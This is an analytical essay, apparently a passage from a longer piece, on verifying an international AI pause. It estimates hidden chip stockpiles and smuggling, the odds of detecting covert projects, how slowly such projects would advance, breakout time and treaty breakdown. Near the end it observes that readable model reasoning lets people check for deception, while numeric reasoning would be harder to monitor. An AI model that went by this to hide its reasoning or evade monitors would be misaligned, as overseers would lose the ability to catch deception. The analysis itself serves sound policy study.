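This growth makes it harder to rule out a hidden stockpile of a given size. Suppose the parties want to be sure that nobody is hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents. If the world stock is 20 million, they have to account for more than 97.5% of it. If the stock is 200 million, they have to account for more than 99.75%. An inspection system that reliably found 98.5% would be good enough in the first case, where it would miss 300,000, but in the second it would miss 3 million, six times the limit. A deal signed earlier can therefore rely on much less precise accounting.

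The same growth makes hiding chips easier, especially for China. At the end of 2025, China had perhaps 1.8 million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled chips, so setting aside 500,000 would have meant taking more than a quarter of its supply from companies that badly wanted it. If China still held about 5% of a world stock of 200 million, it would have 10 million, and 500,000 would be only a twentieth of its supply. The American stock is already so large that the US government could hide 500,000 with less disruption. The AI Futures Project's interval covers only Chinese diversion, but Chinese negotiators would want a similar estimate for the United States.

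### Smuggling as a real-world check

American export controls offer evidence of how many chips can go missing while a government is trying to track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world stock at the time.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the hardware described in indictments and press investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes make up most of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could list only about 86,000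 at Megaspeed's sites.

Most smuggling presumably never becomes public. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have detected about a quarter of it. That alone would imply that more than a million H100-equivalents were smuggled. But some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. After allowing for this, Epoch AI gets a median estimate of 530,000.

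Its other method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters found 70 to 100 distributors, some selling dozens of chips a month and others handling orders of 2,000. Multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, then adding chips that bypass these sellers, gives a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is a weighted blend of the two methods' results.

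Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, building on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Epoch AI also modelled its count of sellers on that think tank's work, so the rough agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

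| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | Chips that escape a working monitoring programme; a researcher's guess |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | Chips that would remain unaccounted for after further tracing |
| AI Futures Project | 200,000 to 2.8 million | Chinese diversion before a 2029 deal; 80% interval, applied to a stock of 200 million |
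| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China through 2025; 90% interval |

The smuggling figures are a good reason to doubt the lower half of MIRI's range. Even Epoch AI's low estimate is 1.4% of the world stock, which is the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The AI Futures Project assumes competent enforcement and a single year of preparation, but the smugglers had at least two years and faced an export-control system that often failed. If a deal came before enforcement improved, the AI Futures Project's interval would probably be too low.

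Smuggling is better evidence of how many chips could disappear from sales records than of how many could stay hidden once inspectors arrived. The smuggled chips only had to get past American export controls. Nobody was inspecting buildings in China, and dealers operated openly enough that journalists could telephone them. Many of the chips probably ended up in ordinary commercial data centres, which Chinese companies would declare under an agreement or which inspectors could find. A covert project would have to collect chips from this scattered market, install them in a few places and keep those places secret.

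### How long a project could stay hidden

A covert project that survives the first count has to survive every later year as well. If the other parties have a chance p of finding it in any given year, the chance that they find it within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of detection each year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
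| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

Even a modest yearly chance makes a ten-year secret risky, but it offers little protection in the first few years.

Nobody has measured p for hidden data centres, but earlier secret weapons programmes give a rough idea of it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret biological weapons programme. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious in 1979, but they got detailed evidence only when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium through the 1980s while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria spent about six years building a reactor before American and Israeli intelligence confirmed what it was in 2007.

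Iran kept its enrichment research secret from about 1985 until 2002, but an opposition group exposed its large plant at Natanz within a couple of years of the start of construction, before the plant had enriched any uranium. Large data centres are likewise much easier to find than small ones.

These four programmes stayed secret for about 50 years in total, which implies a yearly chance of discovery of around 8%. At that rate, the other parties would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a project within five years. Four famous cases are a poor sample, though, and they exclude programmes that nobody ever discovered. Governments suspected some of these programmes years before they could prove anything, so an agreement that allowed inspections on suspicion alone might have exposed them sooner.

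The odds of detecting a secret AI project may be better, because it needs a lot of electricity, hardware with a sales history, and possibly many skilled people. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly chance that someone reports it is about 10% with 100 people and 39% with 500. Rewards and safe exits for whistleblowers could therefore be worth far more than they cost. If AI agents replaced most of the researchers and only 50 people knew, the yearly chance would fall to about 5%.

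A tip from an insider is most useful if inspectors can act on it through a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site that its owner never declared. Satellites and electricity records can narrow the search, and an informant can identify the right building among thousands. This information is much less useful if the host is allowed to refuse or delay the visit.

Catching one part of a network can also expose the rest. According to Epoch AI, investigators who catch a repeat smuggler often learn about earlier shipments. A covert project that spread its chips over many small buildings would make each building harder to find, but it would have more sites to hide. If inspectors had a 2% yearly chance of finding each of 50 sites, or a 0.2% chance for each of 500, their yearly chance of finding at least one would be just under two in three in either case.

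MIRI notes that chips also burn out with use, though it knows of no good estimate of how quickly. If 5% failed each year, a stockpile of 500,000 would shrink to about 300,000 after ten years, and if 10% failed, to about 174,000. Cutting the power would slow the wear, but the project couldn't use the chips while they were off. Wear would limit the project only if tracking of new chips and spare parts works, because otherwise the project could keep making repairs.

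The yearly chance of detection is also unlikely to stay constant, because careless violators will get caught sooner than careful ones. Suppose half of all covert projects face a 40% chance of detection each year and the other half face 5%. The average is 22.5% at first, but after five years most of the careless projects are gone, and the surviving projects face an average yearly chance of only about 8%. Five years without a detection would therefore be weaker evidence of future safety than the table suggests, since it could mean either that nobody is cheating or that the remaining violators are careful.

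Better technology could change this. The AI Futures Project wants to speed up work on AI auditing that protects secrets and on lie detectors, which it calls possible "silver bullet" technologies. A reliable lie detector would let each side question the officials and engineers who would have to know about a covert project. It would need to be extremely accurate, because a device that was wrong 1% of the time would wrongly flag about 50 of every 5,000 honest people tested. The group also sees dangers in the technology and thinks developers should work on it openly, so that no single company or government controls it.

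In the scenario, the two governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, largely because of tools like these. The group thinks the other side would very likely discover a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without these tools, but it is less sure of this.

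## How fast a covert project would advance

A violator with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents could easily exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling on training runs. But reaching superintelligence would also take a great deal of research, and the violator would have far fewer chips for it than the legal AI industry.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a developer with a tenth as much compute would go through one about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

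### Why a tenth of the chips doesn't mean a tenth of the speed

The estimate assumes a tenfold cut in the compute that a developer uses to run experiments, run AI systems that do research, and train new models. Progress slows by less than that because a developer short of chips can drop its least promising experiments first. In the group's simulations, a cut two years before AI could take over a developer's coding slowed progress about fivefold. The slowdown is greater when AI systems do the research, since a shortage of chips then means fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

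A simplified version of the group's model shows what the number depends on. Let a tenfold cut in compute reduce research effort by a factor of 10ᵃ, and let b measure how quickly better methods become harder to find. A developer with smaller training runs needs better methods to reach the same capability, so it runs into the hard problems sooner. Once progress settles into a steady pace, cutting compute by a factor k gives

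slowdown = k^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b)).

With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of about 6. If methods never became harder to find, b would be zero and the factor would be about 4. If they became harder to find very quickly, the factor would approach 10.

The evidence for these parameters is thin. The group polled AI researchers to estimate how much progress depends on compute for experiments, since no controlled experiment has measured this. It says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving today. The underlying AI Futures Model is also quite new, having replaced the model in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* at the end of 2025. For this estimate, the group assumed that a developer can keep improving one model indefinitely. If some advances required training a new model from scratch, a small project would fall further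 behind than estimated.

### Extending the estimate to a 200-fold gap

In Plan A's scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029 go to AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would therefore have 200 times less than open research. If every further tenfold cut slowed progress by the same factor, a relation known as a power law, then

slowdown = 200^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ 62.

This is an extrapolation from the group's estimate, not one of its results. It means the covert project would need 62 years to make the progress open research could make in one year at full speed. The same calculation for 1.5 million hidden chips, the group's median estimate of how many China might divert before detection, gives about 26 years.

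| Hidden H100-equivalents | Gap to open research | Slowdown, best guess | Slowdown across the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200-fold | 62 times | 18 to 120 times |
| 1.5 million | 67-fold | 26 times | 10 to 44 times |

The ranges reflect only the group's uncertainty about a tenfold cut. They would be too narrow if the power law failed over larger gaps.

There is some precedent for using the same speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a factor of about 5, which compounds to about 600 over four tenfold increases. With a factor of 5 instead of 6, the project with 500,000 chips would be about 41 times slower than open research.

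A power law may make the covert project look too fast, though. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example formula in which extra researchers can only partly make up for missing compute. Under that formula, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up research at most 32-fold if compute stayed fixed. With the number of researchers held constant, the formula gives a 3.6-fold slowdown for a tenfold cut in compute and a 28-fold slowdown for a 200-fold cut. A power law based on the 3.6-fold slowdown would predict only a 19-fold slowdown for the 200-fold cut.

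*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete and derives that its growth is proportional to the growth of compute. On that view, a covert project that couldn't add chips would eventually stop improving on its own. But the model rules out an explosion in AI capabilities driven by better software alone, which is the main thing a pause is supposed to prevent.

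The estimated slowdown also depends on what the covert project is compared with. The 100 million research chips would belong to many companies, which would repeat much of one another's research if they kept their work secret. Compared with a single company that had 10 million chips, the covert project would face a 20-fold gap and be about 10 times slower. The 62-fold figure fits best if companies publish their research and build on one another's results, as Plan A would require.

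### A formula for covert progress

A covert project can also use what other people discover. A simple way to combine the two sources is

covert progress per year = s + L × g,

where s is the rate at which the project advances through its own research, g is the rate at which the permitted projects advance, and L is the leaked share. The unit is a year of full-speed work, meaning the progress that open research would make in a year with no agreement. Full speed is therefore a rate of 1, and a covert project that is 62 times slower has an s of 1/62, or about 0.016.

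Under a complete halt, g is zero, so ten years of covert work would yield 0.16 years of progress, or about two months. A slowdown that spread one year of full-speed work over ten years would have a g of 0.1. If half of that progress leaked, the covert project would make 0.016 + 0.05 = 0.066 years of progress a year, about four times as fast as on its own. L depends on how much the parties publish and how well they guard the rest.

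Measuring progress in time is useful when progress accelerates, because s stays steady even while the covert project's AI improves faster and faster. In the group's model, this is because a shortage of chips stretches the whole path by roughly the same factor. The last month of an intelligence explosion might bring more new capability than the first six, but the covert project would still take about five years to make that month's progress.

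The formula also adds the two sources as if they never overlapped. A covert project would rediscover some methods that others had already published, so the sum is too high. But published results could also help the project choose better experiments, which would make s larger than it was in isolation.

The leaked share could even exceed 1. Under Plan A, companies could study new methods if they published them, and the participating governments would then forbid those they judged too dangerous to use. As Forethought points out, a violator could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. A covert project might therefore gain more from public research than the permitted projects, which could not use those methods.

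### Stolen weights and imitation

If spies copied the weights of a leading model, the covert project could use the model to do research. The 62-fold figure already allows for one such theft, because it compares developers that start with equally good models. A covert project that hadn't stolen a model would start further behind.

Later thefts would be a bigger problem in a slowdown than under a halt, when there would be no newer model to steal. Five years into the ten-year slowdown described above, the permitted projects would have made half a year of full-speed progress. The covert project could gain much of that in a day by copying their best model, but would need 31 years to match it alone.

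The AI Futures Project calls for research into whether governments could tell early on that they were able to prevent the theft of model weights. In its scenario, governments become confident enough in their defences to resume scaling in January 2030. The project says they could stay paused for longer if they lacked that confidence.

A covert project that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. If each working copy needed ten H100-equivalents, a project with 500,000 of them could run at most 50,000 copies, and that would leave no chips for experiments. Open research could run ten million copies on its 100 million chips.

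Distillation is a way to imitate a model without stealing it. A developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This mostly transfers abilities the original already has, so it can bring a covert project closer to the permitted models but is less useful for overtaking them. In the formula, it belongs mainly in L. How much capability a project could gain this way is uncertain, and the AI Futures Project wants better methods for putting a limit on it.

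Ordinary competition suggests that followers can do well with fewer chips. Anthropic, which supports export controls, says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" on model intelligence. However, those labs can hire openly, buy services abroad and learn from published work, and their chip disadvantage is much smaller than 200-fold.

### AI systems that do research

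A secret project would find it hard to recruit the best people. One MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 people stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. AI systems that do research could fill that gap, and they are improving quickly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments on eight tasks typical of AI development, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The tested system designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

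Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has grown much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Because these tasks are small, they are a better guide to research on a few hidden chips than to work at a frontier company. But they were also unusually tidy, each with a clear score that typically took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature.

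The efficiency measure also leaves out the compute used to run the AI researcher. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which the H100 time can't have been more than $100. A covert project would have to run its AI researchers and their experiments on the same hidden chips.

TasteVal doesn't test whether AI systems can choose problems worth working on. Anthropic has a separate benchmark for this, called TASTE, in which models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

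Better AI researchers wouldn't necessarily raise s, because open research at full speed would use them too. They would instead shorten the time needed to reach superintelligence at full speed. If that time fell from a year to six months, for example, a project that was 62 times slower would finish in 31 years instead of 62. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research judgement alone could keep progress accelerating, without more chips, rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations.

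### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

The most serious challenge to the 62-fold figure is that many good ideas have needed very little compute. MIRI cites a study by one of its own researchers, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to the main stage of training that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted, and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used. According to MIRI, about two-thirds of the improvements took less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds took fewer than 10²² FLOP in total.

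The hardware figure is less reliable than the figure for total FLOP, which covers all 36 improvements. Barnett found hardware data for only 23 of them, and about 15 of those needed no more than 16 H100s. Of the 13 without hardware data, 10 took more than 10²² FLOP, so the share of improvements that needed so little hardware is probably smaller across the full list.

A covert project of the size discussed here would have far more than 16 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 500,000 of them could repeat the published experiments behind all 36 improvements in about two hours. If chips were needed only to demonstrate good ideas, the shortage would hardly slow a covert project.

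Finding algorithmic improvements takes much more compute than demonstrating them. Barnett notes that the published compute totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. The total FLOP needed for a typical improvement is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett still concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, partly because researchers with fewer chips would learn to use them more carefully.

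Some of the best ideas also show their value only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It can account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. Most of the gain it can explain at 2023 scale came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as runs get larger. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

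This is good evidence that a very small project would gain less from new methods and could overlook the important ones. It is weaker evidence that a project with 500,000 chips would be held back, because such a project could run tests far larger than any in 2023. It would mainly miss ideas that help only at the scale of the permitted projects in the 2030s. Gundlach and colleagues also trained only small models, with at most 29 million weights, and extrapolated from them.

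A single lucky discovery could matter more than any of these averages. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. If a covert project alone found a tenfold improvement that helped its experiments and training equally, its 500,000 chips would be as effective as 5 million. The gap to open research would shrink from 200-fold to 20-fold, and s would rise from 0.016 to about 0.1. Cautious negotiators should probably plan for an s of that size, which is also the upper end of the range for 1.5 million hidden chips.

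## How long a pause can last

A covert project with 500,000 hidden chips might advance 62 times more slowly than open research, or only 10 times more slowly on cautious assumptions. Whether that is slow enough depends on how far the project has to go and how soon the other parties would find and stop it. Nuclear negotiators have dealt with a similar problem for years, using breakout time as their measure.

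### The Iran deal's one-year standard

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two or three months to produce that much.

The negotiators calculated the one-year breakout time from things inspectors could count, because inspectors can't observe breakout time directly. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It kept no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and agreed not to enrich beyond 3.67%. The negotiators could trade these limits against one another, since a country with more centrifuges can stay a year away from a bomb if it starts with less uranium.

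Inspectors visited Iran's declared plants so often that they would probably have noticed a breach within weeks. That would have left governments most of the year to decide on a response, such as sanctions or military force.

### A breakout standard for AI

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, would apply this standard to AI. It defines an AI system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks. Parties would keep permitted capabilities low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from them would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous system. One year might be enough for governments to react, and the rest is a margin for error. If a three-year estimate is three times too long, governments still have a year, whereas the same error in a one-year estimate leaves four months, which may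 not be enough.

The parties could lengthen the breakout time by lowering either the permitted capabilities or the number of chips anyone may hold. The author suggests that allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as risky as allowing an older Anthropic model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many. If a better training method leaked, the parties could restore the breakout time by destroying the weights of their newest models. The author leans toward destroying GPT-6's weights at the start.

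Both adjustments work better against open violations than against covert projects. A lower cap on chips affects only chips that inspectors know about. Destroying weights helps only if nobody has kept a copy. Even then, the best models with public weights would remain available, and the author estimates that these are only six to eight months behind the leading ones.

AI also differs from uranium in that a strong AI system can help develop its successor, while enriched uranium doesn't help anyone build centrifuges. Enrichment does get easier toward the end, since uranium enriched to 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed for a bomb. Suppose AI's help speeds up development, so that developers need a year to get from 60% to 80% of the way to danger but only six months to cover the rest. Freezing at 60% would leave 18 months of full-speed work, compared with six months at 80%,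 so doubling the remaining gap triples the time. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, whereas millions of AI chips already exist and governments don't know where all of them are.

Detection is a bigger problem for the analogy. The Iran deal's one-year breakout period would have started with a breach at a site that inspectors were watching, but a covert AI project could begin in a building they didn't know about. Past secret weapons programmes suggest around an 8% chance of discovery each year. If a project has a breakout time of three years and governments need one year to respond, inspectors have two years to find it. At 8% a year, their chance of finding it in time would be about 15%. Even at 30% a year, it would be only about 50%.

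Two to three years is therefore a sensible target for misuse of declared data centres but much too short for hidden ones. To guard against hidden plants, the Iran deal separately let inspectors monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines for 25. Inspections of chip factories would serve the same purpose in an AI agreement.

### Breakout time under a halt

Under a halt a covert project depends on its own research. If D is the distance to dangerous capabilities, in years of full-speed work, then

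breakout time = D × slowdown.

If a project at full speed would become dangerous in one year, a covert project 62 times slower would take 62 years, and one 10 times slower would take ten. Suppose other governments need two years after discovering the project to confirm what it is, agree on a response and shut it down. They would then have to discover it within 60 years in the first case and eight in the second. Two years may be optimistic, given how long the Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the West began to suspect it.

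| Distance at full speed | Slowdown | Breakout time | Time left to discover the project | Chance it stays hidden that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 times | 62 years | 60 years | Under 1% |
| 1 year | 10 times | 10 years | 8 years | 51% |
| 6 months | 62 times | 31 years | 29 years | 9% |
| 6 months | 10 times | 5 years | 3 years | 78% |
| 3 months | 62 times | 15.5 years | 13.5 years | 32% |
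| 3 months | 10 times | 2.5 years | 6 months | 96% |

The last column assumes an 8% chance of discovery each year. If that chance is 20%, the figure in the second row falls from 51% to 17%, so better detection can offset much of the effect of an overly optimistic speed estimate.

The parties could also end the halt before a hidden project had time to finish, but they can't wait until the last moment. If they end the halt after five years in the second row's case, the hidden project is halfway to danger and needs five more years. Permitted projects that resume at a tenth of full speed need ten years to go the whole distance, so the violator gets there first. To stay ahead, the permitted projects would have to resume at more than a fifth of full speed, which might be faster than anyone thought safe.

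### What a later start costs

Even if talks eventually succeed, each month of ordinary development before a halt shortens D by a month. That month shortens the breakout time of a project that is 10 times slower by ten months, and that of a project that is 62 times slower by more than five years.

Developers may be close to building a superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect one to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even the earliest forecast in the group, Kokotajlo's, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher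 arriving before 2029.

If the aim is to stop before a superhuman AI researcher exists, and one would arrive at the end of 2027, a halt in December 2026 would begin about a year before that point, and a halt in mid-2027 about six months before. The deal in Plan A's scenario comes in 2029, which on the new forecasts would probably be more than a year too late. A halt then could still stop development before superintelligence, but a violator might already have copied a system that could do its research.

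These forecasts depend heavily on one investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that was very unlikely so early under their model. Their other methods mostly place the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

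Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi finds the shift toward earlier dates reasonable but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi also warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027.

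If the forecasts are several years too early, D is larger and a halt is much safer than the table suggests. But negotiators won't know which row of the table applies, and a halt would stop them from finding out by watching further progress. They would need to choose a length that is tolerable even if D is small.

### How fixed limits wear away

A pause can also weaken when everyone complies, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute. If training efficiency tripled each year, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after a little over six years, allow models as capable as the 10²⁷ FLOP ceilings in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would allow at the start.

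The parties could lower the ceiling each year to compensate, but after ten years it would be

10²⁴ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

One H100 could finish a run of that size in about 12 hours. No inspectorate could monitor every computer capable of that.

A ban on research would help a pause last much longer. If it cut algorithmic progress to a third of its usual rate, the slowdown a MIRI researcher expects from losing the top 500 people, methods would improve about 1.44-fold a year. MIRI's ceiling, if fixed, would then take 19 years to become a thousand times looser in effect. If the ceiling were instead lowered at the same rate to compensate, it would be about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP after ten years, still above the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring training runs. A long pause therefore depends much more on the research ban than a short one does, and that ban is the hardest part to verify.

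Erosion also makes violations easier to hide. At the slower rate, a job that took 500,000 chips at signing would take about 13,000 after ten years. That is close to the size at which satellite searches start to miss data centres.

Threefold is an illustrative rate. Gundlach and colleagues found that small training runs gain less from new methods, so a low ceiling might hold up better than this calculation suggests. New kinds of hardware could make it hold up worse. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's list of further research, one reader predicted, without giving evidence for the dates, that computers exploiting physical processes directly would start to become more widely used between 2030 and 2035 and need at least a million times less energy. Even so, a halt that lasts decades has to allow for computing that doesn't come from the few factories that inspectors watch.

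### The risk of breakdown

An agreement can also fail because one of the parties no longer wants it. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project's own analysis puts the chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be

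1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6.3% a year.

That adds up to 28% over five years, 73% over twenty and 86% over thirty.

The risk of failure is probably higher at first. One of Plan A's co-authors puts it at roughly 35–40% within five years, with about half coming from collapse and half from impairment. Combined with the ten-year figure, this implies a yearly risk of 8–10% in the first five years and about 3–4% in the next five. An agreement that had survived several disputes would plausibly be more stable than a new one. If the lower rate continued, the chance of failure within twenty years would be 61–67% instead of 73%.

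Past treaties offer a rough check on these guesses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002 (UIAMP, *The Potential Extension of New START*). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, took effect in 1988 and lapsed after the United States left in 2019. New START ran for 12 years before Russia suspended it, and the Iran deal ran for little more than two before the United States left in 2018. The four agreements all failed, after a combined total of about 75 years in operation, which gives a failure rate of 5.3% a year.

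Counting only treaties that failed makes the rate too high. The first START treaty lasted its full 15 years, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. Including both lowers the rate to about 2.7% a year, or 24% over ten years. The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic than this small sample suggests, which seems reasonable because AI could change the balance of power much faster than missiles did, and the parties would be giving up technology that their companies badly want to sell.

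Recent history also gives little reason for confidence that a pause would last. Over the past 20 years, the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties, as some strategists came to see them as too constraining (Messmer, 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*). Nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight (Uppsala University, 2026). Agreements without oversight are a poor guide to a pause with intensive inspections, but agreements with inspections have failed too.

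Better verification alone can't fix this. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* attributes the breakdown of arms control to states choosing to withdraw from a system that still worked. The United States, for example, left the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and in 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

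Friedman makes the same point about Plan A. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it can't give that state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. A ten-year pause signed in 2027 would have to last through three American presidential elections. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and concessions that each side can reverse, then add to them over time.

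The review *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful. It argues that the case against an AI deal is not obviously stronger than the case in the late 1940s against limiting nuclear weapons, that the world is further from a cold war than it was then, and that the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, was not hopelessly far from working. This is some evidence that rivals could reach an agreement, but not of how long one would last, because the Baruch Plan never took effect.

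Planning a longer pause can give more time even when the risk of breakdown is high. At a risk of 6.3% a year, a pause planned for ten years would last 7.3 years on average, and one planned for thirty would last about 13. But the ten-year pause has a 52% chance of reaching its planned end, compared with 14% for the thirty-year pause. The parties to the longer pause would usually get more years and then return to a race. How bad that would be depends on what they had prepared for a collapse.

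### The risk that a covert project overtakes the deal

Another of Plan A's co-authors estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the permitted projects, or comes close enough to force them to speed up. This person considers a breakdown of the agreement the larger danger, because it is much more likely, at about 50% in the first ten years, and would lead to only slightly better outcomes than a successful covert project.

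The two risks overlap because discovering a covert project could itself cause a breakdown. The chance of avoiding both would be 50% if they overlapped completely and 30% if they never occurred together.

According to a reader who quoted it in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, *AI 2040* gives a Chinese covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worth making. The 20% figure covers more cases, including projects that only force the others to hurry. The reader disagreed with the conclusion, arguing that China might sign the deal to slow America down and also run a covert project, since it would benefit from the deal even if the project failed. If so, a low chance of success is a weak deterrent unless getting caught has serious consequences.

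### More time, or better use of it

Scher and colleagues at MIRI set no end date for their halt because nobody knows how much time safety research will need. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty proposal, compares AI development to driving toward a cliff without knowing where the edge is. The parties could end the halt early if the safety problem turned out to be easy, but if it turned out to be hard, a halt with a fixed end might expire before anyone had solved it.

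The Plan A co-author who gave the 20% figure thinks the length of a pause matters less than how much safety work gets done and whether that work applies to the kind of AI that will eventually be dangerous. If a pause had begun before the transformer was invented, researchers might have had to discard most of their results. Permitting somewhat stronger systems would let researchers study them and use them as assistants.

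Developers could also use a pause to choose safer but less efficient methods. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient but would be much harder to monitor. A company that refused to switch could fall behind in a race, but under an agreement all developers could keep the readable method and make up for the lost efficiency with extra compute.

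This co-author believes that five well-used years could reduce the danger more than ten years of waiting at a low level of capability. Their rough guesses for the odds of a great future are 95% with ten years of well-executed Plan A, 50% with ten years of simple compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% figure seems to be conditional on the agreement surviving. If there is a 30–50% chance that the agreement survives and no covert project pulls ahead, and a failed agreement is no better than no slowdown, the overall odds fall to 43–58%.

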